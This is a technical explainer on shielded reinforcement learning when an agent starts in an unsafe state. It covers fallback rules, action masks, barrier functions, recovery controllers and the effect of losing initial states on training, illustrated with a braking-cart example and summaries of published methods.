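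For the cart, the entry would record that contact at speed 2 is certain from (5, 4) and include the bumper test that justified permitting it. The operator should keep counting every contact as a violation of the original rule, whatever its speed. If the count keeps rising, too many runs are starting too close to the barrier.

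## Does restricting the agent's actions help when none is safe?

Forbidding some of the agent's actions cannot turn a losing state into a winning one, because the agent could already avoid those actions. A ban can still limit the damage. The shield has to allow some action even when none is safe, because a system such as a moving cart keeps moving whether or not the agent acts.

### Fewer actions, fewer strategies

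Let A(s) be the agent's actions in state s, and let A′(s) ⊆ A(s) be the actions that remain after a restriction that leaves at least one in every state. Let W and W′ be the winning regions before and after the restriction.

1. From any state s in W′, the agent has a strategy that uses only the remaining actions and avoids a violation whatever the environment does.
2. Those actions were available before the restriction and had the same outcomes, so the agent could already follow this strategy.
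3. Therefore s belongs to W.

So W′ ⊆ W, and any state outside W is also outside W′. At (5, 4), a cart that is forbidden to hold or accelerate can only brake, and braking still ends in contact.

The same argument works with probabilities. Removing actions only removes policies, so the minimal risk cannot fall.

A shield restricts the agent's actions. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that a shield that never blocks the safest action leaves the minimal risk of every state unchanged. Such a shield prevents the agent from taking more risk than necessary, but it cannot reduce the risk below that minimum.

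### Where a restriction helps

A restriction can change the verdict if the verifier asked whether *every* policy is safe. Removing actions can raise the minimal risk but can only lower the maximal risk, the probability of a violation under the most dangerous policy:

minimal risk before ≤ minimal risk after ≤ maximal risk after ≤ maximal risk before.

At (7, 4) with perfect brakes, allowing only braking lowers the maximal risk from 1 to 0, so every remaining policy is safe. At (5, 4), the minimal and maximal risks are both already 1, so no restriction can change them.

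Restricting *another* agent can enlarge the winning region. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone shares a grid with a second drone, which is modelled as actively trying to collide with it. If the delivery drone's initial state were losing in such a model, banning the second drone from certain streets could make that state winning, because the second drone is part of the delivery drone's environment and the ban removes some of its possible behaviours. The second drone must obey the ban in reality for this to work. The ban adds nothing if one controller flies both drones and can already keep the second one out of those streets.

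Restrictions can also limit damage. At (5, 4), a ban on holding and accelerating reduces the highest possible contact speed from 5 to 2, although the state is still losing under the original rule.

### Adding a stronger brake

*Adding* an action can make a losing state winning. Suppose the engineer fits the cart with an emergency brake that lowers the speed by 2 in one step, but not below 0. From (5, 4), this brake takes the cart to (3, 2), and two steps of ordinary braking then stop it two units from the barrier, so (5, 4) is now a winning state.

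If the cart can use the emergency brake at every step, the winning region grows at every speed above 1:

| Speed | Largest losing distance with the ordinary brake | With the emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 |

Some states remain losing. From (1, 3), even the emergency brake takes the cart one unit forward, into the barrier.

The new emergency brake has to work in reality as well as in the model. Suppose it fails on 5% of attempts, leaving the speed unchanged, while the ordinary brake always works. From (5, 4), the cart has time for only one useful attempt with the emergency brake, so its minimal risk is 5%. This is far lower than 100% but still exceeds a 1% threshold.

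The engineer also has to add the emergency brake to the shield's model and recompute the winning region. A policy network trained with three actions has no output for a fourth, so she must either retrain it or use a post-shield that can apply the brake itself.

### What the shield does when its list is empty

If the engineer cannot add an action, the shield needs a rule for states in which no action is safe enough. Let r(s, a) be the probability of a violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as safely as possible, and let r\*(s) be the lowest of these values. With a threshold λ, the shield's list is

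L(s) = {a : r(s, a) ≤ λ},

which is empty when r\*(s) exceeds λ.

The simplest rule is a *predefined fallback action* f, such as braking or landing:

allowed(s) = L(s) if L(s) is not empty, and {f} otherwise.

This rule guarantees that the agent always has an action, but not that the action is good. Braking suits the cart because it is never worse than the alternatives. Landing may suit a drone over a field but not over a crowd. The shield needs no risk estimates to choose f, so it can use the rule even in a state that its model doesn't contain.

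A *default policy* can choose different actions in different states. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, describe the shield as a function S(s, a) that is 1 for allowed actions and 0 for blocked ones. If π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy chooses a, the shielded policy is

π_S(a | s) = π(a | s) · S(s, a) / Z if at least one action is allowed, and π_default(a | s) otherwise,

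where Z is the total probability that π gives to the allowed actions. The paper doesn't specify the default policy, so the formula by itself guarantees nothing about what happens in an unsafe state.

The researchers' shield blocks an action in a given state only after some agent has taken it there with catastrophic results. They give the example of a chain of states in which both available actions always lead to the next state and the last state is unsafe. The agent's mistake is entering the chain, because it cannot avoid the unsafe state afterwards. If a run begins inside the chain, the agent has made no such mistake, and the shield can learn nothing useful from that run.

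A shield that knows the risks can allow *only the safest actions*. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, combine this with a fixed threshold:

allowed(s) = L(s) if L(s) is not empty, and {a : r(s, a) = r\*(s)} otherwise.

The agent always has an action available, and if it keeps taking the safest one, its total risk is r\*(s). The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues also allows any action with r(s, a) ≤ r\*(s) + κ, where κ is a margin. One such choice raises the total risk by at most κ if the agent takes the safest action from then on. In both cases, the shield returns to the ordinary threshold as soon as an action meets it.

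A *relative threshold* applies one rule in every state. The shield of Jansen and colleagues allows

{a : δ · r(s, a) ≤ r\*(s)},

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5 it allows actions that are up to twice as risky as the safest. The researchers chose a relative rule because a fixed threshold can leave the agent with no action in states where everything is risky. The safest action always passes, so this cannot happen. But the rule puts no limit on the total risk, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may still violate the specification with high probability.

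### The same rules on the cart

Suppose the cart's brakes fail on 1% of attempts. At (7, 4), braking has a risk of 3.94%, while holding or accelerating makes contact certain. With a threshold of 1%, the list of allowed actions is empty. The relative rule with δ = 0.5 allows actions with a risk of up to 7.88%, so it permits only braking.

The relative rule can be stricter than a fixed threshold when the risk is low. At (11, 4), braking has a risk of 0.06% and holding has a risk of 3.94%. A 5% threshold would allow both, but the relative rule blocks holding because it is more than twice as risky as braking. If the safest action has no risk, the relative rule blocks every action with any risk, unless δ is 0.

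The relative rule stops working when the minimal risk r\*(s) is high. No action has a risk above 1, so δ · r(s, a) is at most δ, and every action passes once r\*(s) reaches δ. Suppose the brakes fail on 20% of attempts. The minimal risk from (7, 4) is then 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. With δ = 0.5, the rule allows the cart to accelerate into the barrier, although braking would save it in about 41% of runs.

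Cano Córdoba states the relative rule in terms of the probability of *avoiding* a violation:

1 − r(s, a) ≥ λ · (1 − r\*(s)).

Here λ is a relative factor, so with λ = 0.5, an action passes if its chance of staying safe is at least half the best available. At (7, 4) with 20% brake failures, this version blocks accelerating, which has no chance of staying safe. It is more lenient when the risk is low, since an action with a 50% risk passes even if another action has none. An example in the thesis seems to mix up the two versions. Its limit of 20% for a minimal risk of 10% fits the formula of Jansen and colleagues, but the formula in the thesis would allow a risk of up to 55%.

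The table compares the rules in three situations, using a 1% threshold for those that need one.

| Rule | (7, 4), 1% brake failures | (7, 4), 20% brake failures | (5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 3.94% | 59% | 100% |
| Threshold without a fallback | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Predefined action: brake | brake | brake | brake |
| Only the safest actions | brake | brake | all three |
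| Margin κ of one percentage point | brake | brake | all three |
| Relative rule on risk, δ = 0.5 | brake | all three | all three |
| Relative rule on avoidance, λ = 0.5 | brake | brake | all three |

At (5, 4), every action has a risk of 1. The relative rule on risk requires only that δ ≤ 1, which is always true, so it allows the agent to accelerate. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting δ to 1 in critical situations to enforce the safest choice, but here all three actions are equally risky. If the agent's reward favours speed, it may well accelerate and make contact at speed 5.

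The shield therefore needs a second criterion to break the tie, such as contact speed. Delaying the collision as long as possible would not break it, because braking and holding both lead to contact on the second step. A predefined braking action avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on comparing risks.

### A mask that blocks every action

Pre-shields for neural networks usually work through an *action mask*, a list with a 1 for each allowed action and a 0 for each blocked one. The network gives every action a a score z(a), and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

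p(a) = m(a) · exp(z(a)) / Σ m(b) · exp(z(b)),

where m is the mask and the sum covers all actions b. Suppose that the network would brake with a probability of 10%, hold with 30% and accelerate with 60%. At (7, 4) with perfect brakes, the mask allows only braking, whose probability rises to 100%.

At (5, 4), an exact shield blocks all three actions, so every numerator and the denominator are 0. The formula then has no value, and what the program does depends on how it implements the mask:

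- If it sets the scores of blocked actions to minus infinity, the calculation produces an error or the value "not a number". During training, this value can spread into the network's weights and make them useless.
- If it replaces the scores with the same large negative number, all actions become equally likely, and the cart accelerates with a probability of one third.
- If it subtracts the same large number from every blocked score, the differences between the scores remain. Apart from rounding errors, the network keeps its original preferences and accelerates with a probability of 60%.

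In the last two cases the program continues without warning, and the cart may accelerate even though the mask forbids it. Deep Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest estimated value, has a similar problem. If every action is blocked and given a value of minus infinity, the program may pick the first action in its list.

The program should therefore check whether the mask is empty before applying it, and use the fallback if it is. The condition in Shperberg and colleagues' formula does this, but it doesn't cover the case where the policy gives every allowed action a probability of 0. Z is then 0 even though the mask isn't empty. Heck and colleagues handle this case by choosing uniformly among the allowed actions.

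### Online shielding and its successors

Jansen and colleagues tested their relative rule on the game Pac-Man, with a shield that looked 10 steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, the share of games won during training rose from 4% without the shield to 84% with it. With two ghosts in a larger maze, it rose from 4% to 40%, and with three ghosts in a still larger one, from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. The researchers explain that looking 10 steps ahead is not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded by three or four ghosts. Once he is surrounded, every move may be so risky that the relative rule blocks few or none of them.

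Computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours. Könighofer and colleagues avoided such long preparation by computing the shield while the agent moves. Their *online shielding* suits tasks where the agent decides only at certain points, such as the crossings in a maze. While the agent travels to the next crossing, the shield calculates the risk of each available direction based on where the other agents might be by then.

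The researchers tested the method on a two-player version of the game Snake. In 200 computations for each setting, looking up to 17 steps ahead never took more than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. The method doesn't guarantee that the calculation will finish before the agent arrives, so they recommend it only where the agent can safely wait. A moving cart can't safely wait, so it needs a fallback action in case the calculation is late, even in a winning state.

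With a 15-step shield, a simple learning agent never lost a training game to a collision. After training, the shielded agent won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for the unshielded one. The shield stayed on during these 100 games, so the results don't show that the agent itself had learned to avoid collisions.

A later experiment with neural networks separated the two effects. The researchers trained four agents, one without a shield and three with different kinds of shield, and had each play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

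| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| The same, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| 50% threshold, with a penalty for each blocked action | 741 | 925 |

With a shield, all four agents performed about equally well. Without one, the agent that had trained unshielded did best, probably because it had experienced the consequences of its mistakes. These experiments did not test unsafe initial states. The simple agent never collided in training, so it must always have started where it could avoid a collision.

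Work from 2026 moves towards stronger guarantees but often assumes a safe start. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which computes shields from a fixed dataset, assumes that an action within the threshold is always available. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues handles an empty list of allowed actions, but its margin allows every action when all are equally risky.

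Heck and colleagues address the lack of a limit on total risk. They prove that, when some risk is permitted, no shield can both guarantee the limit and allow every safe policy. Suppose the agent enters one of two branches at random, and each offers a risky action. A policy that takes the risk in only one branch may be safe, while one that takes it in both is not. The shield has information only about the agent's current branch, so it cannot distinguish the two policies in the branch where both take the risk.

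The paper's solutions take the agent's history into account. An *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would behave as safely as possible in the branches it didn't enter. It adds up the extra risks the agent takes and allows only the safest actions once the total exceeds the threshold, which gives a limited guarantee. The paper's other shields fully guarantee that the agent meets the threshold, and they allow more policies as they process more recorded or new runs. But all these guarantees assume that at least one policy meets the threshold from the initial state, so they don't apply to the cart at (5, 4) unless the threshold is 100%.

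## Can the agent be steered back into the safe region?

A shield can guarantee the agent's return to safety in two cases. In the first, the agent has already broken the rule but can survive the violation and end it, as when a drone starts inside a no-fly zone. In the second, the state is acceptable but lies outside the region that the engineer has certified, as with the cart's state (7, 4) when the test is d > v²/2.

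An agent in a losing state has no guaranteed way to reach the winning region W without a violation. If it had one, that state would already belong to W. Any return without a violation therefore depends on luck.

### A deadline for leaving

A drone that starts inside the zone has already broken the rule "never be inside the zone", so the safety automaton enters its error state immediately and stays in it, even after the drone has flown out. The engineer needs a rule that the drone can still satisfy, such as "from step k onwards, never be inside the zone".

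Suppose the drone moves like the cart, where d is its distance from the edge of the zone and v is its speed towards that edge. Unlike the cart, it can fly backwards, so v can be negative. The drone is inside the zone when d is 0 or less. If it hovers three units inside, at (d, v) = (−3, 0), flying out as hard as possible takes it through (−2, −1) and (0, −2) to (3, −3), which is outside the zone, in three steps. If it starts from the same place but is flying inwards at speed 2, it has to stop first and needs five steps.

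A backward computation finds every state that can meet the deadline:

1. Compute W for the rule "never be inside the zone", counting only what happens from now on. Call this set R₀.
2. Form R₁ by adding every state in which some action leads into R₀ whatever the environment does.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are k rounds. R_k contains exactly the states from which the agent can meet the deadline.

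For the drone, the first round adds (0, −2), the second (−2, −1) and the third (−3, 0). The computation has to start from W rather than from all states outside the zone, because at (1, 4), for example, the drone is outside but even full braking takes it inside on the next step. If other rules still apply, such as a ban on hitting buildings, each round must exclude states that break them.

The losing state (5, 4) is much less serious for this drone than for the cart. Full braking takes the drone through (2, 3), (0, 2), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (2, −2). It spends four steps in the zone and leaves it for good on the sixth, so it meets a deadline of six steps but not five. The cart reaches a solid barrier on the second step, so a longer deadline would not help it.

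A shield for this rule allows an action if the drone can still meet the deadline afterwards. With k = 10, a drone at (−3, 0) could therefore stay in the zone for several steps before leaving. To get it out as soon as possible, the shield should allow only actions that lead to a state from an earlier round.

The words "from step k onwards" also matter because they rule out a return to the unsafe region. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) uses a weaker rule for an unmanned aircraft, which must leave a restricted zone within two time steps but may go back in afterwards. That rule suits the paper's scenario, where an operator wants to watch a location inside the zone and expects the aircraft to return whenever it can, but it would not suit a drone that should never have been in the zone.

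### Control barrier functions

For continuous systems, engineers often use a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the state that is at least 0 in the safe set and negative outside it. At every moment, the controller must choose an action for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. A typical program picks the action closest to the agent's choice that satisfies this condition.

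In the safe set, the condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches 0, so the system never leaves. Outside the safe set, −γh is positive, so h has to rise. Solving the inequality gives

h(t) ≥ h(0) · e^(−γt).

From h = −1, the guarantee is that h(t) is at least −e^(−γt). This bound approaches 0 but never reaches it.

For example, let h be a drone's distance in metres from the edge of a no-fly zone, negative inside, and suppose that the drone can set its speed directly. With γ = 1 per second, a drone 1 metre inside has to fly outwards at 1 metre per second or faster. When it is 10 centimetres inside, 10 centimetres per second is enough. A drone that always flies at the minimum speed the condition allows is still 37 centimetres inside after one second, 5 centimetres after three and 7 millimetres after five.

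One remedy is to aim beyond the edge. If the engineer replaces h with h − 0.1, the drone heads for a point ten centimetres outside and crosses the edge after at most 2.4 seconds. Another is a *finite-time* condition, which demands more speed near the edge. For negative h, one version is

dh/dt ≥ γ · √|h|,

which brings the drone to the edge within 2√|h(0)|/γ seconds, or two seconds in this example. At one centimetre inside, it requires ten centimetres per second, compared with one under the original condition.

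All these conditions assume that some action satisfies them. If the drone's top speed is 10 metres per second and it starts 20 metres inside, the original condition with γ = 1 requires 20 metres per second, so no action satisfies it. But the drone could still get out in two seconds at top speed, so an unsatisfiable condition doesn't prove that the agent cannot return. Lowering γ to 0.5 makes the condition satisfiable but also allows a slower return.

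For the cart at (5, 4), no choice of γ helps. Let h = d − 1 − v(v − 1)/2, which is at least 0 exactly in W. With discrete steps, the condition becomes

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state), with γ above 0 and at most 1.

At (5, 4), h is −2, so it would have to rise for the agent to return to the safe region. Full braking reduces the distance and the stopping distance by the same amount, v − 1, so h stays at −2 until contact. The other two actions lower h further.

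*Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2023) takes hardware limits into account. At each step, the controller plans several steps ahead, treats the safety constraints as soft and looks for the plan with the smallest total violation. This minimum is 0 wherever a plan without violations exists, and elsewhere it measures how far the system is from such a state. A second calculation chooses the action closest to the agent's that keeps the total planned violation no higher than this minimum.

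Suppose the drone is 20 metres inside the zone and can move at most 10 metres in each one-second step. Without the safety margins that the method adds, the best plan passes through depths of 20, 10 and 0 metres, a total of 30. The total falls to 10 after one step and to 0 after two. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that a system starting in a region around the set of states with a total of 0 approaches that set. The general guarantee is again asymptotic and depends on an accurate model. For the cart at (5, 4), the method would find the plan with the smallest violation, but it could not prevent contact.

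### Recovery as handing back control

Earlier work on shields uses "recovery" in another sense. A *k-stabilizing* shield, which Bloem and others introduced in 2015, corrects a system's wrong output at once. It may then deviate from the system's outputs for at most k consecutive steps before it hands control back. The specification holds throughout, so "recovery" means that the shield's outputs match the system's again.

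Humphrey and colleagues found that no such shield exists for their aircraft, for any value of k. In their example, a planner orders the aircraft to stay in the restricted zone, but the shield moves it out because of the two-step rule. The planner still assumes the aircraft is in the zone and sends it to a waypoint next to its assumed position. The aircraft can reach that waypoint only by a detour. If the operator keeps changing the destination, the aircraft may never catch up with its assumed position.

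Their *admissible* shield handles this better. It guarantees agreement within some number of steps when it can. Otherwise, it chooses the deviation that ends soonest for at least some future behaviour of the system. For example, if the operator lets the aircraft wait at a waypoint, the shield has time to catch up. It can also handle further errors during the recovery, whereas a k-stabilizing shield no longer minimizes its deviations after a second error.

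Neither guarantee applies to an unsafe initial state. Humphrey and colleagues call an output wrong if the system could guarantee meeting the specification before that output but not after it. From a losing state, the system cannot guarantee this even before its first output, so no output counts as wrong and the shield has nothing to correct.

The idea behind admissible shields is still useful there. An ordinary safety game rejects both actions available to the drone next to the building. A shield that looked for the action with some chance of success would send the drone north, which is sensible because the wind isn't adversarial. However, success isn't guaranteed.

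### A backup controller with a learned model

If the initial state is acceptable but uncertified, a *backup controller* may be able to bring the agent into the certified region. If it can, the state is *recoverable*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that tests for recoverability while the agent runs.

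The engineer supplies a simple backup controller and a certified region that the system never leaves under that controller. The program uses *Gaussian processes* to learn how the system responds to actions. This statistical method attaches a margin of error to each prediction, and the margin is wide where there is little data.

Before each step, the program does the following:

1. It starts from the measured state, with an allowance for sensor error.
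2. It predicts the next N states, assuming that the agent's proposed action comes first and the backup controller acts from then on. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability.
3. It checks that every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and that the last one lies in the certified region.

If the check succeeds, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

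Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the difference between recoverable and irrecoverable starts with a pole balanced on a moving cart. Two runs start outside the certified region, both with the pole within its permitted angle. The backup controller brings the system into the certified region from the recoverable start, but the predicted states exceed the permitted limits from the irrecoverable one.

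The check's result depends on the proposed action and on N. Suppose the backup controller for the braking cart always brakes, and the certified region contains only carts that stand still in front of the barrier. At (7, 4), the check succeeds if the agent proposes braking and N is at least 4. It fails if the agent proposes holding, because the cart would move to (3, 4) and then hit the barrier. With N = 3, it fails even for braking, because the cart is still moving after three steps. To judge an initial state, the engineer should therefore let the backup controller choose the first action too, and use a large enough N.

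The paper's safety theorem assumes that every initial state is in the certified region. The proof shows by induction that, at each step t, the backup controller can still return the system to safety with probability at least 1 − ε_t, where ε_t is the risk tolerated at that step. Starting in the certified region establishes the base case. A recoverable start outside the region could also establish it, if the engineer counts its risk towards the total. From an irrecoverable start, the backup controller can still serve as a fallback, but without the theorem's guarantee.

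At the end of training, the shielded agent had no safety violations in any of the ten simulated tasks, with five training runs per task. The table compares its average return (total reward) and safety rate on four tasks with those of two other methods. Dynamic model predictive shielding also uses a backup controller, but it requires an exact model of the system and was tested without disturbances or sensor noise. Constrained policy optimization has no shield and is designed only to keep expected violations low.

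| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Dynamic model predictive shielding | Constrained policy optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, second reward | 30.7 (100%) | 65.1 (100%) | 152.0 (98.0%) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 (100%) | 81.2 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 (100%) | 20.2 (100%) | 15.3 (93.9%) |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (97.6%) |

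The perfect safety rates describe the end of training. Early on, while the learned models were still inaccurate, the shielded agent did violate the safety rules. The theoretical bound is also lower than the measured rates. With a tolerance of 0.01% per step, it is 98% for an episode of 200 steps and 90% for one of 1,000. (The paper's table of results gives a tolerance ten times smaller, which doesn't fit these bounds.)

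In the hopper task, the certified region was so small that the check rejected almost every state, and the shield replaced the agent's action at every step. The robot earned 1,000 points for staying upright but never hopped forward under its learned policy. A state that fails the check may therefore be safe. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the shield's usefulness depends on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the certified region. The evidence for the region is 256 simulated runs for each candidate size, which is weaker than a proof that the robot never leaves it.

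For the pole task, the paper gives a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for the pole's initial angle, but the permitted range is only −0.2095 to 0.2095. About 58% of episodes would then start outside the permitted range, which would contradict both the theorem's assumption and the perfect safety rate. The 0.5 is probably a typo for 0.05, the usual limit in this benchmark. If so, the task provides little evidence about recovery from unsafe starts.

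The check also assumes that the predictions follow a Gaussian distribution. On the obstacle courses, statistical tests rejected this assumption at every step from the 12th to the 20th, although the measured skew was small. The assumption makes the check faster, because establishing a tolerance of 0.01% by sampling would take about 46,000 simulated runs for each decision.

### Learning the backup policy

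An engineer who has no backup controller can train one alongside the agent with *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021). This method has one policy for the task and another for recovery, and switches to the recovery policy when a learned estimate of the risk is too high. According to *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the estimate is of the risk when the two policies are used together, so the method can reject actions after which the recovery policy alone would keep the agent safe.

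RECREG instead measures the risk of taking the proposed action once and then following the backup policy. It allows the action if this risk is below the tolerance for the current step. The method has three versions. The exact version uses the true transition probabilities, the model-based version estimates them from data, and the model-free version learns the risk directly. In all three, the learning rule gives blocked actions a value of 0 so that the agent stops proposing actions that are rewarding but unsafe.

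RECREG also accepts rules with deadlines. In one test grid, an agent that enters a cell marked B must reach a cell marked M and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. An automaton with 22 states tracks this rule. Combining it with the grid's 225 cells enlarges the model to up to 4,950 states.

The safety theorem for RECREG makes a weaker assumption about the initial state than the theorem for the Gaussian-process shield does. It requires the backup policy's risk from that state to be below the overall threshold ε, but the state need not be in a certified region. The tolerances ε_t for the individual steps must also add up to at most ε. Under these conditions, the total risk is at most ε.

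This conclusion doesn't always follow. Suppose ε is 5% and an episode has 100 steps, each with a tolerance of 0.05%. The first step carries an unavoidable risk of 4%, and the backup policy is safe afterwards. The start meets the theorem's assumption. On the first step, the agent's action fails the check, the backup policy acts and 4% of runs end in a violation. In the remaining runs, the agent can still take a risk of almost 0.05% at each of the other 99 steps, which brings the total to about 8.6%. The proof omits the risk from the first step because it assumes that every earlier step stayed within its tolerance.

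The error is easy to correct. The backup policy's expected risk stays the same while it acts, and each action by the agent raises that risk by at most the step's tolerance. The total risk is therefore at most the initial risk plus the sum of the tolerances. In the example, the engineer should subtract the initial risk of 4% from the threshold and divide the remaining 1% among the steps. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a scheme that deducts each step's immediate risk from a running budget. This scheme avoids the problem if it includes the backup policy's steps.

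At (5, 4), the assumption fails for any threshold up to 100%. The learned backup policy may not brake there, because RECREG trains it to minimize only the probability of a violation, which is 100% whatever the cart does. The policy needs a tie-breaker such as contact speed, as do the shields that compare risks.

The table shows how often the three versions obeyed the rule in four of the test tasks, along with the required rate.

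| Task | Required | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | 98.5% | 96.1% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Grid with the ten-step rule | 99% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 89.4% |

These are averages over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs. The exact version met the requirement or came within sampling error of it. The versions that had to learn the risk did worse in the largest environment, Mini Pacman, which has 8,124 states. The model-based version was safer there than the model-free version, but its normalized return was only 0.063, compared with 0.912. For the ten-step rule, the paper's appendix gives a lower requirement of 97.5%, which all three versions met.

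The theoretical guarantee for the model-based version also requires far more data than an agent could collect. Under its formula, with the settings the paper lists for Mini Pacman, the agent would need to visit each state-action pair trillions of times.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested another version, which uses neural networks, on the game Seaquest. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shielded agent violated this rule 2.5 times per 10,000, compared with 17.9 for the same learning method without a shield, and its average score was higher (2,700 compared with 2,440). But the shield allowed a 1% risk at every step in episodes of up to 27,000 steps, which doesn't usefully limit the total risk.

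### What can go wrong on the way back

A deadline limits how long a violation lasts but not the harm it causes. A drone that leaves a no-fly zone within six steps can still hit an aircraft on the second step. The quickest way out may lead over a crowd, so the engineer has to include such hazards in the computation, either as states to exclude or as a risk to minimize. The Gaussian-process shield can handle moving hazards if their behaviour is known, but learning that behaviour remains an open problem.

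The learned models may also be least reliable in unsafe states, where the agent most needs them. A shielded agent collects most of its data in states that the shield accepts, so it has little data from unsafe ones. At best, the Gaussian process gives a wide margin of error there and the check fails. If the model is badly calibrated, the margin may be too narrow, and the shield may accept a route back to the safe region that doesn't work.

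Finally, the program has to detect when the agent is back in W. If position readings can be off by ten centimetres, a drone that appears just outside the zone may still be inside it. The shield should return control only when every position consistent with the readings lies in W. It should also account for speed, because a drone already outside the zone may be moving too fast to stay there.

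## What does an unsafe initial state mean for training and deployment?

Training resets a simulated agent thousands of times, so a few unsafe initial states can affect both what the agent learns and how safe it appears. A deployed system may start only once, from a state its operator did not choose.

### Violations that no policy could avoid

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws the initial state from a *reset distribution*. Designers often pick a simple one, such as a uniform distribution over a range of positions and speeds, and may not notice that it includes losing states.

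Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use an example that is small enough to check by hand. A point moves along a line with position p and velocity v, and the agent sets its acceleration to any value between −1 and 1. The point must stay between −1 and 1, although the reward draws it towards −2 or 2. Each episode starts with p and v between −1 and 1, so no start is already in violation. But a point moving right at speed v needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so it is in a losing state if p is above 1 − v²/2. The possible starts form a square with an area of 4. The losing states, counting both directions, have an area of

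2 · ∫₀¹ (v²/2) dv = 1/3,

which is one start in twelve. Of the 4,096 starts in the researchers' evaluation, 350 were losing, close to the expected 341.

Even a perfect controller would therefore break the rule in 8.5% of these episodes. An engineer who saw only the 91.5% safety rate might keep trying to improve a controller that cannot be improved. The rate depends on the reset distribution. If the initial speed were at most 0.5, only one start in 48 would be losing, and the same controller's safety rate would be about 98%.

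Researchers often report only the total number of safety violations. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) count all violations during training. On one simulated navigation task, the version of their shielded agent with the simplest penalty had 9,354 violations in a million frames, compared with 24,996 for an unshielded agent that learned from an adaptive penalty. The comparison is fair if both agents faced the same kinds of start, but the totals don't show how many of the 9,354 violations a better agent could have avoided. The paper's stated goal is zero violations or the lowest number the environment permits, which allows for some violations being unavoidable.

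### What the agent learns from them

Suppose the cart earns one point per unit of speed at each step and loses 100 points when it hits the barrier, which ends the episode. From (5, 4), full braking earns 3 + 2 − 100 = −95. Holding speed and then accelerating earns 4 + 5 − 100 = −91, the highest possible total. The agent learns to hit the barrier at speed 5 because the penalty is the same at every speed. A penalty of 10 times the square of the contact speed would correct this, because full braking would then earn −35, while holding speed and then accelerating would earn −241.

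Penalizing every blocked action also gives the agent misleading feedback. At (5, 4) the shield blocks all three actions, so it penalizes braking too. A neural network that generalizes from this state to similar ones may then become less likely to brake at (7, 4), where braking is the only safe action.

Unsafe starts can also make the training problem unsolvable. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formulates safety as a constraint on every initial state that the reset distribution can produce. If one of these states is losing, no policy satisfies the constraint, however rarely that state occurs. Many algorithms enforce a constraint with a multiplier, a weight on safety that rises for as long as the constraint is broken. For a losing state, the multiplier never stops rising. If all starts share one multiplier, safety eventually outweighs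 the reward everywhere, even in states where the agent could have earned reward safely.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that training against the worst case fails in a different way. In this training, an adversary repeatedly picks the start from which the current policy does worst. For a self-driving car, it could pick an extreme snowstorm and a speed at which any driver would lose control. Every policy crashes from that start, so none counts as better than another. Because the adversary keeps picking it, the agent doesn't learn to drive in good weather either.

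### Leaving unsafe starts out

The simplest remedy is to discard every initial state outside the winning region W and draw another. The constraint then becomes achievable, and every remaining violation is due to the policy. Filtering can also ensure that a theorem's assumptions hold. For example, Goodall and Belardinelli assume in RECREG that the backup policy is safe enough from every initial state.

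But the agent then gets no practice in unsafe states. If a deployed cart is at (5, 4), its network has to extrapolate from states in which going faster was often harmless.

A cautious filter also removes starts that the agent could have survived. With the test d > v²/2, it would discard (7, 4), where the agent most needs to learn to brake. In large systems nobody can compute W exactly, so designers have to estimate which starts are safe. In a deterministic environment, one safe test run proves that a safe policy exists from that start, but a crash doesn't prove that none exists, because the policy tested may have been bad.

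So and colleagues train a classifier that takes this into account. It learns from starts where some policy has already stayed safe and from the results of the current policy. Suppose the first source has a weight of 80% and both sources are equally likely to contain a particular start. If an earlier policy stayed safe from that start but the current one always crashes, the ideal classifier gives it a score of 0.8. An impossible start gets 0 because no policy can stay safe from it. A trained network only approximates these scores, so it can still misclassify an impossible start as possible.

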